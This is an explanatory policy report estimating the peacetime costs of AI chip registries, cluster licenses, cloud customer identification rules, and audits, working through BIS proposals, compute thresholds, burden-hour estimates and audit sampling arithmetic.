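# What Chip Registries and Licenses for AI Clusters Cost Before Any Crisis

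## What chip registries and cluster licenses would require

A chip registry is a government record of the specialized processors that firms use to build artificial intelligence. It lists who made or owns them and, in some versions, where they are. A cluster license is a permit that a firm would need before connecting a large number of those processors into one system. Some policy researchers have proposed both tools as groundwork for giving governments the ability to halt development of the most advanced AI. The peacetime cost of these tools is what firms, governments and the public pay for them each year while no halt or emergency is in force.

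### Chips, clusters and thresholds

An AI chip is a data-center processor built to train or run AI models. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, is still the usual unit of comparison, although newer chips such as the GB300 are several times faster. One H100 performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Training a leading model on a single chip would take centuries, so developers use fast networking to connect thousands of chips into a cluster, which works on one task as if it were a single computer.

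Every scheme needs a threshold, the amount of computing power above which a duty applies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two easily confused units used for thresholds: FLOP, the total number of operations in a training run, and FLOPS, the number of operations that hardware can perform each second. The European Union's AI Act uses FLOP and attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Registries and licenses use FLOPS because they govern hardware. A cluster rated at 10^20 FLOPS could reach the European threshold in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, at its full rated speed.

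US export controls use a third measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and about twice that at 8 bits, and scores roughly 15,800 either way.

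Governments have set very different thresholds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second combined with networking above 100 gigabits per second (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). At 16-bit precision, that is about 100,000 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, chose 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, for a license rule of November 2026 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The two rules serve different purposes, but a scheme that used the BIS threshold would start at clusters more than a hundred times smaller than one that used the executive order's, so any cost estimate depends heavily on which threshold is chosen.

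### Why the records would come before a crisis

A government cannot enforce a halt on chips it cannot find, and chips are hard to find once they have scattered. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that millions of AI chips already exist and that, to their knowledge, nobody tracks them centrally. From a distance the chips look like any other computer equipment, and an owner can hide them among ordinary servers. Scher and Thiergart therefore put little faith in hunting for secret data centers and prefer to track chips from the factory onward, since fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced ones. Each year without records adds to the stock of chips that investigators would later have to trace. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so records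 that cover only very large clusters could miss a run that uses several smaller ones.

### Five designs

Suppose Nvidia sells 20,000 chips to a server manufacturer. The manufacturer builds them into racks for a cloud company, and the cloud company rents the racks to an AI developer. A government could collect information at any point along that chain, and the five designs differ mainly in where it would do so.

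Under a sales register, chip makers give the government the serial number, model and first buyer of each chip they make. They could file at every sale or in monthly or quarterly batches. In the example, only Nvidia files, and the register doesn't show where chips go after the server manufacturer buys them. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a larger version, a "global compute supply registry", in which chip makers, fabrication plants and suppliers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international body. Inspectors would compare these reports with factory logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud firms.

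An ownership register would require every owner, including server manufacturers and cloud companies, to declare which chips it holds and where they are, and to file again whenever chips change hands. A dealer in used servers would therefore file far more often than a company that buys once and keeps its machines for five years. The government would have an up-to-date record of who holds which chips and where. The "chain of custody" that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe is an ownership register in which owners would also declare what they use the chips for, and auditors could check those declarations against usage logs. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that chip makers produce millions of these chips a year and that the chips are easy to carry, so they want the system to be automated.

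Under cluster reporting, a firm with a cluster above the threshold notifies the government at fixed intervals but doesn't need approval. BIS proposed quarterly reports in 2024. The reports state who runs the cluster, where it is and how much computing power it has, but don't track individual chips. In the example, the cloud company reports if its racks exceed the threshold, and otherwise nobody does.

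Customer identification applies to rented computing power, so it does not cover developers that own their chips. Cloud firms verify who their customers are and repeat the check when an account changes hands or its use grows sharply. They keep the records, and in most versions they share little with the government unless it asks or a customer looks suspicious. The Commerce Department has proposed a rule of this kind for foreign customers. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also require customers above a set level of computing power to document their AI projects, and would require cloud firms to turn away anyone they had not verified.

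A cluster license requires a firm to get government approval before it acquires, builds or operates a cluster above the threshold. The firm applies once for each project and again when the cluster grows or the license expires. The government receives the plans while it can still change them, and it can refuse approval or attach conditions. Of the five designs, this is the only one that makes a firm wait for approval. It is also the only one that requires officials to decide on each cluster, so the government needs the staff and expertise to do so.

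Governments can combine the designs. A license is hard to enforce without some record of who holds chips. A sales register is a natural starting point for an ownership register because officials can use it to work out whom to ask next.

### What the proposals claim about feasibility

In 2024 Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, evaluated a US policy of registering chips and reporting their transfers. The Biden administration was then in office, and the group expected that any such policy would come through an executive order directing BIS to write the rules. The group's reasoning about cost has held up better than that forecast. Nvidia and AMD held more than 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips, and most other designers rented out access to their chips instead of selling them, so BIS could have run a register of manufactured chips by dealing with two or three companies.

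The group also found legal precedents. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern weapons exports, already require American firms to report certain transfers. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The group said a register "would not independently reduce innovation" because it restricts nothing. It acknowledged, however, that a register would make later restrictions, such as caps on a company's computing power, easier to impose.

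Only the sales register has low overhead. Tracking chips from owner to owner would require every buyer to report, and many buyers are abroad. Convergence Analysis found no US precedent for making two foreign organizations report a transfer between themselves. It judged that such a requirement would mean drastically expanding the foreign direct product rule and would provoke allies. It also described BIS as severely underfunded, which an executive order could not fix because new money generally has to come from Congress. A sales register would also miss the many AI chips that Google designs and installs in its own data centers, unless the rules treated Google as its own first buyer.

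The argument that reporting rules would not hurt innovation rests on the absence of restrictions, which are the most obvious way a rule can slow an industry down. Even without restrictions, though, reporting takes staff time, and a leak of sales data could harm a firm.

Scher and Thiergart describe two registries for use in international agreements. In their chip ownership and location registry, chip owners and data-center operators would tell a central regulator which chips they hold and where, and update the record with the new owner and location after every sale. A separate data-center registry would cover buildings that hold no AI chips today but could hold them later. They suggest registering any data center that draws more than one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s, and estimate that the world has between thousands and tens of thousands of such sites. Many of these sites run email,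 payroll or video and have no connection to AI development, so a large group of firms outside AI would have to register.

Scher and Thiergart rate both registries as highly feasible and achievable in under a year. By "high" feasibility they mean that they know of no major technological hurdle. The time estimate assumes political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They add that many of their mechanisms would take substantial effort from thousands of people, which they assume would be easy given such will. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings. The rating is good evidence that a registry needs no new invention, but poor evidence about peacetime cost, because it assumes an emergency-level commitment that would remove the limited budgets, reluctant firms and competing official priorities that make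 a peacetime scheme expensive or slow.

### The law in December 2026

In the United States, the measures closest to these designs come from export control. The November 2026 BIS rule requires a license to export AI chips to data centers that provide computing power above its threshold to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster, it also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS issued in January 2025 and announced four months later that it would not enforce. The White House revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for cluster reporting, in January 2025. Congress is close to adding more export measures. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on December 4 that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, had agreed to attach three chip-export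 bills to the annual defense bill. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track exported chips, by inspection, company attestation or a location signal, as Newsroom America reported in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June, would let cloud firms voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS (2026), in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*. These current and proposed measures all concern exports or foreign users, and none would make an American firm register or license a cluster it builds at home for American customers. In Europe, the EU's 10^25 threshold applies to models, and Britain relies on voluntary agreements with developers to test models before release, as Ansari notes.

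### What counts as a cost

Paperwork is the easiest cost to see. Firms' staff collect the data, put it into the required form, file it and correct mistakes. Agencies express this work in burden hours, their estimate of the staff time firms need to meet a reporting duty. The government also has to pay officials to process the filings. Checking the filings costs more, but without checks a firm can hide chips by leaving them out. Finding such omissions takes inspectors, audits or location verification, which is any technical method of confirming that a chip is at its recorded location.

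Licenses would cause most of the delay. AI chips lose value quickly as faster models appear, so a firm that waits months for permission to use a finished data center loses money every day. Some firms would also postpone orders or shrink a cluster to stay below the threshold, and those decisions would not show up in a count of license applications.

The cost of exposing secrets is harder to estimate, because in most years no leak occurs. A competitor could learn a good deal about a developer's plans from a list of who bought which chips and where they are, and a thief or a foreign intelligence service could learn where to look. The expected annual cost is the chance of a leak that year multiplied by the damage it would do, and both numbers are uncertain.

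Two further costs, barriers to entry and lost competitiveness, depend on how firms respond. Barriers to entry rise because some compliance work takes about the same effort whatever a company's size. If a license application cost $200,000 in legal and engineering time (an invented figure), it would add $2 per chip to a cluster of 100,000 chips and $200 per chip to a cluster of 1,000. A country loses competitiveness when developers build abroad, or foreign customers choose another country's suppliers, to avoid the scheme. This reduces tax revenue and hurts workers and local suppliers as well as the regulated firms.

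These categories overlap, so simply adding them up can count the same cost twice. For example, a data center that moves to another country because a license took too long could be counted under both delay and competitiveness. A license fee is a cost to the firm but income to the government, so the cost to the public as a whole is the work that officials do. Adding the fee to that cost would count the work twice.

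### Counting only the added cost

A scheme's cost should be measured by how much it adds to what people would spend without it, since firms already do much of the work. A company with thousands of chips, each worth tens of thousands of dollars, lists them for its accountants, tax return and insurers. Exporters file papers on what they ship and to whom. Cloud firms already record hardware configurations, chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw to bill customers and catch fraud, according to Ansari, who rates this layer of monitoring as deployable now.

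The two methods can give very different estimates. In an invented example, a cloud firm spends 2,000 staff hours a year on its hardware inventory, and a new ownership register raises that to 2,150. At $100 an hour, the register costs the firm $15,000 a year, but an estimate that counted all the inventory work would put the cost at $215,000. Similarly, under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the US law that governs federal forms, an agency may leave out work that firms do in the normal course of business if it can show that the work is usual and customary.

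That proviso matters because even a firm with good records cannot comply for free. Someone still has to match serial numbers to the government's format, reconcile the asset list with what is in the racks, and have a lawyer approve a statement that carries penalties if it is wrong. Existing records also have gaps. Ansari notes that the data cloud firms collect covers only their own systems, not machines that organizations run on their own premises. A laboratory with its own cluster and an informal inventory would be much less prepared than a large cloud firm.

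The baseline also changes with the law. The November 2026 BIS rule exempts some shipments to US-headquartered users in five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, from its license requirement but requires exporters to report them. For those shipments, a sales register introduced in 2027 would partly duplicate a report exporters already file, so it would add less cost than if it had been introduced a year earlier. The cost of the existing report counts as a cost of the BIS rule.

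## Counting who is covered and what the paperwork costs

An estimate of paperwork costs starts from four numbers: how many firms a scheme covers, how many filings each firm makes in a year, how many hours a filing takes, and what an hour of staff time costs. Firms also do some work only once, such as writing procedures and adapting databases. Analysts usually spread that setup cost over several years and add a share of it to each:

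annual cost = (firms × filings per year × hours per filing × hourly cost) + (firms × setup cost per firm × yearly share)

In an invented scheme, 50 firms each file four times a year. If a filing takes 10 hours and an hour costs $125, the recurring cost is $250,000 a year. If each firm also spends $10,000 on setup, spreading that evenly over ten years adds $50,000 a year across all the firms. US agencies usually apply a discount rate as well, because a firm that spends $10,000 today gives up what it could have earned on the money. At 7 percent over ten years, the yearly share is about 13 percent of the setup cost, and setup adds about $67,000 a year.

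The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates hourly cost by doubling the average wage for an occupation to cover benefits and overhead. Its proposed rule for cloud firms, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), puts this at $118 for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer. Those rates are probably low for AI companies, whose engineers earn far more than an average operations manager. But the count of covered firms matters more, because a wrong wage might throw the total off by a factor of two or three, while a wrong count can throw it off by a factor of nearly a hundred, as the same proposal shows.

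### From thresholds to chips

A cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach a threshold of 10^20 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, but only about 50,500 with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. Developers train models in both formats. When BIS proposed a reporting rule with this threshold in 2024, it referred to a cluster's "theoretical maximum" for AI training. It excluded sparsity, a shortcut that raises a chip's rated speed by skipping zeros, but it didn't state a number format. The quoted phrase suggests the faster format, but a firm with 70,000 H100s could have argued that it was exempt.

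The gap is wider for newer chips. According to Nvidia's specifications, a GB300 can perform roughly 2.5 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits, 5 quadrillion at 8 bits and 15 quadrillion at 4 bits. A firm would need 40,000 GB300s to reach the threshold at 16 bits but only about 6,700 at 4 bits, a format some developers have begun to use for training.

TPP removes most of this ambiguity because it adjusts for bit length and uses the highest result. The November 2026 BIS rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. Each GB300 scores about 60,000 because of its 4-bit speed. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so three racks would exceed the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also adds up the chips in linked data centers, so a firm can't stay below the threshold by spreading a cluster over connected sites.

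Real clusters need more power per chip than Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1,000 H100s per megawatt implies, because servers, networking and cooling also use electricity. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that republishes data from the research group Epoch AI, lists two clusters of 10,000 H100s, one at Imbue and one at Tesla, that each draw 15 megawatts. At that rate, one megawatt runs about 670 H100s. A GB300 rack draws about 140 kilowatts, which allows about 500 chips per megawatt before counting the power used for cooling.

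| Threshold | H100s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 operations per second, at 16 bits | 101,000 | 40,000 |
| 10^20 operations per second, at 8 bits | 50,500 | 20,000 |
| 12 million TPP | 760 | 200 |
| 1 megawatt | 670 to 1,000 | about 500 |

The last column shows why a fixed threshold covers more firms as chips get faster. A university or startup that replaces 300 H100s with 300 GB300s moves from well below the TPP threshold to well above it.

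The largest clusters have also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* describes 1,000 H100s as 1 percent of the leading cluster at the end of 2024, so that cluster had the power of about 100,000 H100s, almost exactly the 10^20 threshold at 16 bits. By late May 2026, Meta's Prometheus site had reached the equivalent of about 760,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. A site can contain more than one cluster, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the threshold equaled the world's largest cluster at the end of 2024 and only about an eighth of a leading site 17 months later. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing power grows even faster, since newer chips do more work per watt.

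A fixed threshold for training runs also covers more models over time. The first notable model above 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's dataset was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI extrapolated from the trend at the time and expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

An agency can respond by raising the threshold, and Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions as needed. BIS cited this as a reason the number of covered firms might not grow much. But each revision takes staff time, and every firm near the threshold has to work out again whether it is covered. Anyone estimating the cost of a ten-year scheme should therefore state whether they assume a fixed or rising threshold.

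### How many clusters lie above each threshold

Public data give only a minimum count of the sites above the highest threshold. By mid-2026, Epoch AI listed at least three American sites far above 10^20 operations per second, even at 16 bits: Meta's Prometheus, Amazon's New Carlisle and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July. Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China had the equivalent of about 66,000 H100s in September 2025. An American rule wouldn't apply to it, but a cluster that size is above the threshold at 8 bits and below it at 16, so the missing number format matters a lot.

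The number of firms differs from the number of sites. Anthropic uses both Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, which Amazon owns. A rule that covered both cluster owners and developers of large models would reach Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI through these three sites alone. It would almost certainly also cover Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and some cloud firms that specialize in AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* said that the group's tracking project started with 13 of the largest AI data centers in the United States, which is again only a partial count. The calculations below assume, as a working guess, that the 10^20 threshold would cover 25 American firms.

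The lower thresholds cover far more clusters, and the data about those clusters are worse. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, a dataset it has since retired, lists more than 500 clusters and supercomputers. Epoch AI estimated that these held 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance as of March 2025. For recent years, it included clusters equivalent to at least 1,000 H100s, which is close to both the TPP threshold and the one-megawatt threshold. If the missing clusters resemble the listed ones, the world had roughly 2,500 to 5,000 clusters of the kind Epoch AI tracked.

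That figure could be wrong in either direction. The dataset includes planned clusters and older machines well below 1,000 H100s, so the number above the threshold was smaller at the time, but construction since March 2025 has raised it. Many clusters are outside the United States, and one cloud firm can own dozens. Guesses of 300 and 1,000 American firms above 12 million TPP are both defensible. The one-megawatt threshold would cover more firms than either guess if it applied to every data center of that size, including the many that contain no AI chips.

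### The 2024 cluster-reporting proposal

BIS proposed cluster reporting rules in September 2024 in the Federal Register notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A company, university or individual would have had to notify BIS of a training run above 10^26 operations, or of acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above 10^20 operations per second with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. The executive order had set the networking threshold at 100 gigabits per second, so the proposal would have left out some clusters that the order covered.

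Firms would have had to email notices to BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October, and each notice had to include activities planned for the next six months. A firm that expected to finish a cluster in September would therefore have reported it by April 15. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the firm would have had 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the firm had 14 days to resubmit them, and BIS could keep sending them back until they were complete. If BIS wanted clarification, the firm had seven days to respond, although it could ask for more time.

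A firm with no further activity would still have had to email BIS for seven more quarters to confirm that it had nothing to report. A company that built only one cluster would have filed at least eight times over about two years. The confirmations would have been quick to write, but someone had to remember to send them, and missing one would have broken the rule.

BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, but didn't say how many hours a notice or a set of answers would take. It separately estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". With 15 companies, each would spend 333 hours a year, or about two weeks of one person's work each quarter. At the hourly rates in the cloud proposal, that time would cost $39,000 to $52,000 per company and $590,000 to $785,000 in total. With five companies,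 each would spend 1,000 hours a year, at a cost of $118,000 to $157,000. A burden of 5,000 hours is impossible if no companies are covered, which suggests that BIS didn't derive the two estimates from one calculation.

These are small sums for the firms involved. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, the chips alone for a cluster of 100,000 H100s cost $2.5 billion. Paperwork of $52,000 a year is about 0.002 percent of that.

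Most of the 5,000 hours probably had little to do with clusters. The proposed rule listed four topics for BIS's questions, and all four concerned AI models:

- training activities and the security around them
- who owns and holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior
- the results of safety tests
- other information about safety and reliability

The executive order also required firms to report the location and computing power of their clusters, but firms can look those up quickly. Reporting only that information would take much less time. If each quarterly notice took 10 hours (an invented figure), each firm would spend 40 hours a year instead of 333.

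The table below applies both figures to BIS's upper count and to the two guesses from the previous section.

| Coverage | Firms | Models and clusters (333 hours each) | Clusters only (40 hours each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's upper count, 2024 | 15 | $0.6 million to $0.8 million | $0.07 million to $0.09 million |
| 10^20 threshold, late 2026 | 25 | $1.0 million to $1.3 million | $0.12 million to $0.16 million |
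| 12 million TPP, late 2026 | 1,000 | $39 million to $52 million | $4.7 million to $6.3 million |

Two years of growth in the industry add less than a million dollars to the cost of the original design. Lowering the threshold to 12 million TPP multiplies the cost by 40. The bottom row is the least certain, because it rests on the assumption that a firm with 800 chips would spend as long on a filing as Meta would. The smaller firm has less to report but fewer staff who know how to prepare a filing.

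BIS never put the proposal into force. AGORA (2024), a public database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as unfinished in November 2024, and the White House revoked the underlying executive order two months later. The power to compel answers came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defense. A later administration could propose a similar rule under that act, as long as Congress keeps it in force. Because the proposal never took effect, nobody has been able to compare the 5,000-hour forecast with actual filings. BIS did run a mandatory survey of AI developers in January 2024, and the time those companies spent on it would be the best available check.

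### The 2024 cloud customer-identification proposal

BIS gave far more detail about the costs of its other 2024 proposal, published that January. That proposal would require American firms that rent out computing infrastructure to verify their foreign customers. Each firm would write a customer identification program, update it at least once a year and certify to the government every year that the program complied. It would also have to make sure that foreign resellers of its services did the same, and report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. The identification duty has no computing threshold, so it would cover even a customer who rents one ordinary server. A scheme limited to rented AI chips would involve fewer customers and probably fewer firms.

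The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the yearly cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million, more than 600 times as much. BIS used a 3 percent discount rate for the low figure and 7 percent for the high one, but this explains almost none of the difference, because the low figure would still be only $276,633 at 7 percent.

Most of the range comes from the number of firms. For the low case, BIS counted 25 core cloud providers and assumed that a fifth already had a suitable program, leaving 20. For the high case, it added all 1,812 American firms in a census category called telecommunications resellers and assumed that every one would need a program. BIS acknowledged that most of these firms would probably not be affected, because they don't resell cloud services, but it used the whole category because it had no data on how many do.

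The rest of the range comes from the cost per firm, where two assumptions matter most. The first is how many new foreign accounts a firm opens each year, which BIS put at 100 in the low case and 1,000 in the high case. Checking each customer takes an operations manager about 20 minutes and costs about $39, so the yearly cost per firm is $3,894 or $38,940. The second is how much work program updates take. In the low case, a firm makes one update a year, which takes 36 hours and costs $4,872. In the high case, it makes three, which take 104 hours each and cost $39,624 in total. Customer checks and program updates together account for 84 percent of the high total.

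Mixing the low and high assumptions shows how much each contributes. All four totals below use the 7 percent discount rate.

| Number of firms | Cost per firm | Firms | Average per firm | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 20 | $13,800 | $0.28 million |
| Low | High | 20 | $93,500 | $1.9 million |
| High | Low | 1,837 | $13,800 | $25 million |
| High | High | 1,837 | $93,500 | $172 million |

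The range is also wider than the real uncertainty, because BIS raised the number of firms and the number of accounts per firm together. Its low case implies 2,000 new foreign accounts a year industry-wide, and its high case implies 1.8 million. But adding resellers mostly spreads the same foreign customers across more firms. If foreigners opened 200,000 accounts a year, checking them would cost about $7.8 million at BIS's rate, whether 25 firms or 1,837 did the work.

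A more plausible estimate would start by setting the number of accounts. With 200,000 accounts, 200 firms and BIS's high assumptions for everything else, the total is about $19 million a year. This is not a forecast, because the numbers of accounts and firms are invented. But an agency could find both numbers by surveying the industry, which would narrow the cost range far more than better estimates of staff time would.

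#### The burden hours

US law also requires agencies to state the burden in hours. In its proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that 897 firms would spend 274 hours each to get started, and that 929 firms would then spend 91 hours each to update and certify their programs. It also estimated that 692 firms would spend 184 hours each dealing with foreign resellers and reports about foreign customers. Together these come to about 457,000 hours, which would cost $54 million to $72 million at BIS's hourly rates.

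The three firm counts are midpoints. BIS averaged 20 and 1,837 to get 928.5, which it rounded to 929. The first number is a count of cloud providers and the second consists almost entirely of telecommunications resellers, so 929 is not a separate estimate of the size of the industry. The other two counts come from similar averages.

The hours per firm can also mislead. The 274 hours consist of 12 hours to read the rule, 80 to write the program and about 182 to check new customers. BIS called all of this initial work, but elsewhere in the proposal it said that customer checks would recur every year. Adding them to the 91 hours for updating and certifying gives about 273 hours a year, three times as many, so a cloud firm that used the published 91 hours to plan its staffing would hire too few people. The 91 hours also allow for only one program update a year, although the high case in the dollar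 tables has three. With three updates, the 91 hours would become 195 and the yearly total about 377.

#### The government's own cost

BIS estimated the cost to the government at $409,200 and gave its formula as 500 notifications, each reviewed by two staff members for 10 hours apiece, at $102.30 an hour. Those factors multiply to $1,023,000, two and a half times the stated total. At that hourly rate, $409,200 covers 4,000 hours of work, which would be right if each reviewer spent four hours on a notification, or if BIS expected 200 notifications instead of 500. The proposal doesn't show which number is wrong.

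The 500 notifications don't match the rest of the estimate either. If 929 firms had to certify their programs every year, BIS would receive at least 929 certifications. Reviewing them all at the printed rate would cost about $1.9 million, or about $41,000 in the low case of 20 firms.

BIS published no government cost for cluster reporting, but the same formula gives a rough figure. If 25 firms each filed four notices a year, and two officials spent 10 hours on each notice, the review would cost about $205,000 a year. This covers reading the notices and asking questions about them, but not visiting data centers to verify them.

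#### Where the proposal stands

The cloud rule is still a proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) listed it as not enacted in March 2025, and BIS has not issued a final version since. It has a stronger legal basis than the cluster-reporting proposal because the duty to identify foreign customers rests on Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021. Only the parts about foreign resellers and AI training came from the order that the White House revoked in 2025. BIS could therefore finish a narrower version without those parts, which would lower the high cost estimate by about $18 million and the low one by about $39,000.

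### What burden hours leave out

Burden hours cover time spent on a known task and leave out the cost of being unsure what the task is. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, objected that the cloud proposal defined the services it covered without "a coherent and rational scope" and that BIS had not explained well enough what a compliant "risk-based" program would require. A trade association has an interest in finding rules unclear, but the objection bears directly on cost. BIS allowed 10 hours for a lawyer to read and understand the rule, or $1,570 per firm. At the same rate, a firm that needed 100 hours of legal advice to find out which of its products were covered would spend $15,700 before checking any customers.

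Penalties make firms more cautious still. Under the cloud proposal, a firm could face civil penalties for unintentional violations and criminal penalties for deliberate ones. It would also be liable for failing to report a training run that it should have known about. A careful firm would review more customers than the rule covers, ask outside lawyers to confirm its decisions and keep more records. An estimate of 20 minutes per account leaves out this extra work.

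The cost of management attention is harder to estimate. BIS counted only operations managers and lawyers, but senior executives would probably want to read a certification that exposes the company to penalties. Under the cluster-reporting proposal, BIS could also have asked a question and required an answer within seven days. The people able to answer it might have been engineers in the middle of a training run, when an hour of their time costs the company more than their hourly pay.

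The dollar tables for the cloud proposal count only staff time. They leave out software, identity-checking services and secure storage, even though firms would have to keep verification records for two years. They also count only new accounts, while the 2021 order covers existing ones too. If a large provider had 200,000 foreign customers when the rule took effect, checking them at BIS's rate would take about 67,000 hours, at a one-time cost of $7.9 million. A provider also can't know which customers are foreign without asking all of them. *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, makes this point when it describes the proposal as requiring firms to track the identities of all customers and verify the foreign ones.

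Some of these omissions would partly offset others. A provider with hundreds of thousands of customers would automate the checks, and an automated check takes much less than 20 minutes of a manager's time. BIS has probably overstated the labor cost per account for the largest firms while leaving out the cost of the software that would reduce it. A small reseller has less reason to buy such software, so 20 minutes may be about right for it.

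Duplicate filings add work that no single estimate includes, because each agency counts only the hours for its own form. In the cloud proposal, BIS said that the rule would not duplicate any other federal rule. Eight months later, it published the cluster-reporting proposal. If both rules had taken effect, a cloud firm that built a cluster above 10^20 operations per second and rented it to a foreign AI developer would have reported the cluster under one rule and the developer's training run under the other. Much of the information would have been the same, but the forms, deadlines and definitions would have differed. BIS did avoid one overlap by proposing that companies that had fully answered its January 2024 survey report only what had changed since then.

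## The cost of checking that the records are true

The paperwork estimates assume that firms fill in their forms correctly. A government that doesn't check the forms pays only to read them, but it can't tell how many entries are wrong. Faisal reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Many of those computers presumably left the factory with papers naming a lawful buyer.

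A register can list a chip that isn't where its owner says it is, or it can leave a chip out. Sworn statements, audits and location tests mainly catch the first error, because they start from the list. To find missing entries, officials have to compare owners' declarations with chip makers' sales records. If Nvidia sold a million chips in a year and owners declared 970,000, officials would need to find out who has the other 30,000. Comparing the records is cheap if both use the same serial numbers, but tracing the missing chips isn't cheap.

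| Method | Who pays | Chips already installed | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement | Owner | Works | Very little |
| On-site audit | Government or exporter, plus the host's staff time | Works | Escorts, and sometimes stopped servers |
| Location test | Chip maker for the software, owner for installation, government or chip maker for the servers | Works fully only on chips that can sign their replies | Little once running |
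| Feature built into the chip | Chip maker, then buyers through the price | Doesn't work | None at first, but possibly slower chips |

### Sworn statements

In a sworn statement, or attestation, a company officer confirms that the firm still has every chip on its list. If a manager spends 20 hours counting the chips and a lawyer spends five reviewing the count (both hour figures are invented), the statement costs about $3,100 at the hourly rates BIS used in its cloud proposal. A thousand firms filing one statement a year would spend about $3.1 million annually.

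The statement makes lying riskier but doesn't detect it. That risk may be enough to deter a large cloud company with a reputation and executives to protect, but it does little to stop a shell company that plans to resell its chips and disappear.

The Chip Security Act is a bill to track exported chips. A June 2026 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would accept attestations only from companies headquartered in the United States, their subsidiaries, and others that the Commerce Department considers reliable. American companies would also have to certify that they keep secure control of the chips until disposal. A firm that sells its old servers through a broker without tracking them might have to change that practice before it could sign, and the change could cost more than the attestation itself.

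### On-site audits

The basic cost of an audit program is easy to calculate:

annual cost = sites visited × inspector days per visit × day rate

*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate prepared for Congress by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), puts the average compensation of an added BIS employee at $240,000 a year. Over about 240 working days, that gives a day rate of $1,000.

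Suppose two inspectors each spend three days at a site, one day traveling and one day writing their report. Those ten inspector days cost $10,000, and travel adds perhaps $4,000. If two of the host's managers accompany the inspectors for three eight-hour days, their time costs another $5,700 at BIS's rate of $118 an hour. The total is just under $20,000.

| Sites visited each year | Inspectors | Government cost | Hosts' cost | Total |
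|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | $0.7 million | $0.3 million | $1.0 million |
| 500 | 21 | $7.0 million | $2.8 million | $9.8 million |
| 10,000 | 417 | $140 million | $57 million | $197 million |

Fifty sites would be two for each of the 25 firms assumed to exceed the 10^20 threshold. Five hundred sites is a fairly low guess for the 12 million TPP threshold. Ten thousand is within Scher and Thiergart's range for the number of data centers worldwide above one megawatt.

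Inspectors don't need to visit every site every year. If they picked 100 of the 500 sites at random each year, the cost would fall to about $2 million. If ten of the 500 had filed false records, the inspectors would have about a 90 percent chance of visiting at least one of those ten. Each cheater would still have only a 20 percent chance of a visit, so the penalty would have to be more than five times the gain from cheating to deter a firm that weighed the two.

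Sampling also works inside a data center. If 1 percent of the listed chips are missing, a random check of about 300 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The required sample is nearly the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000, so large sites are much cheaper to audit per chip.

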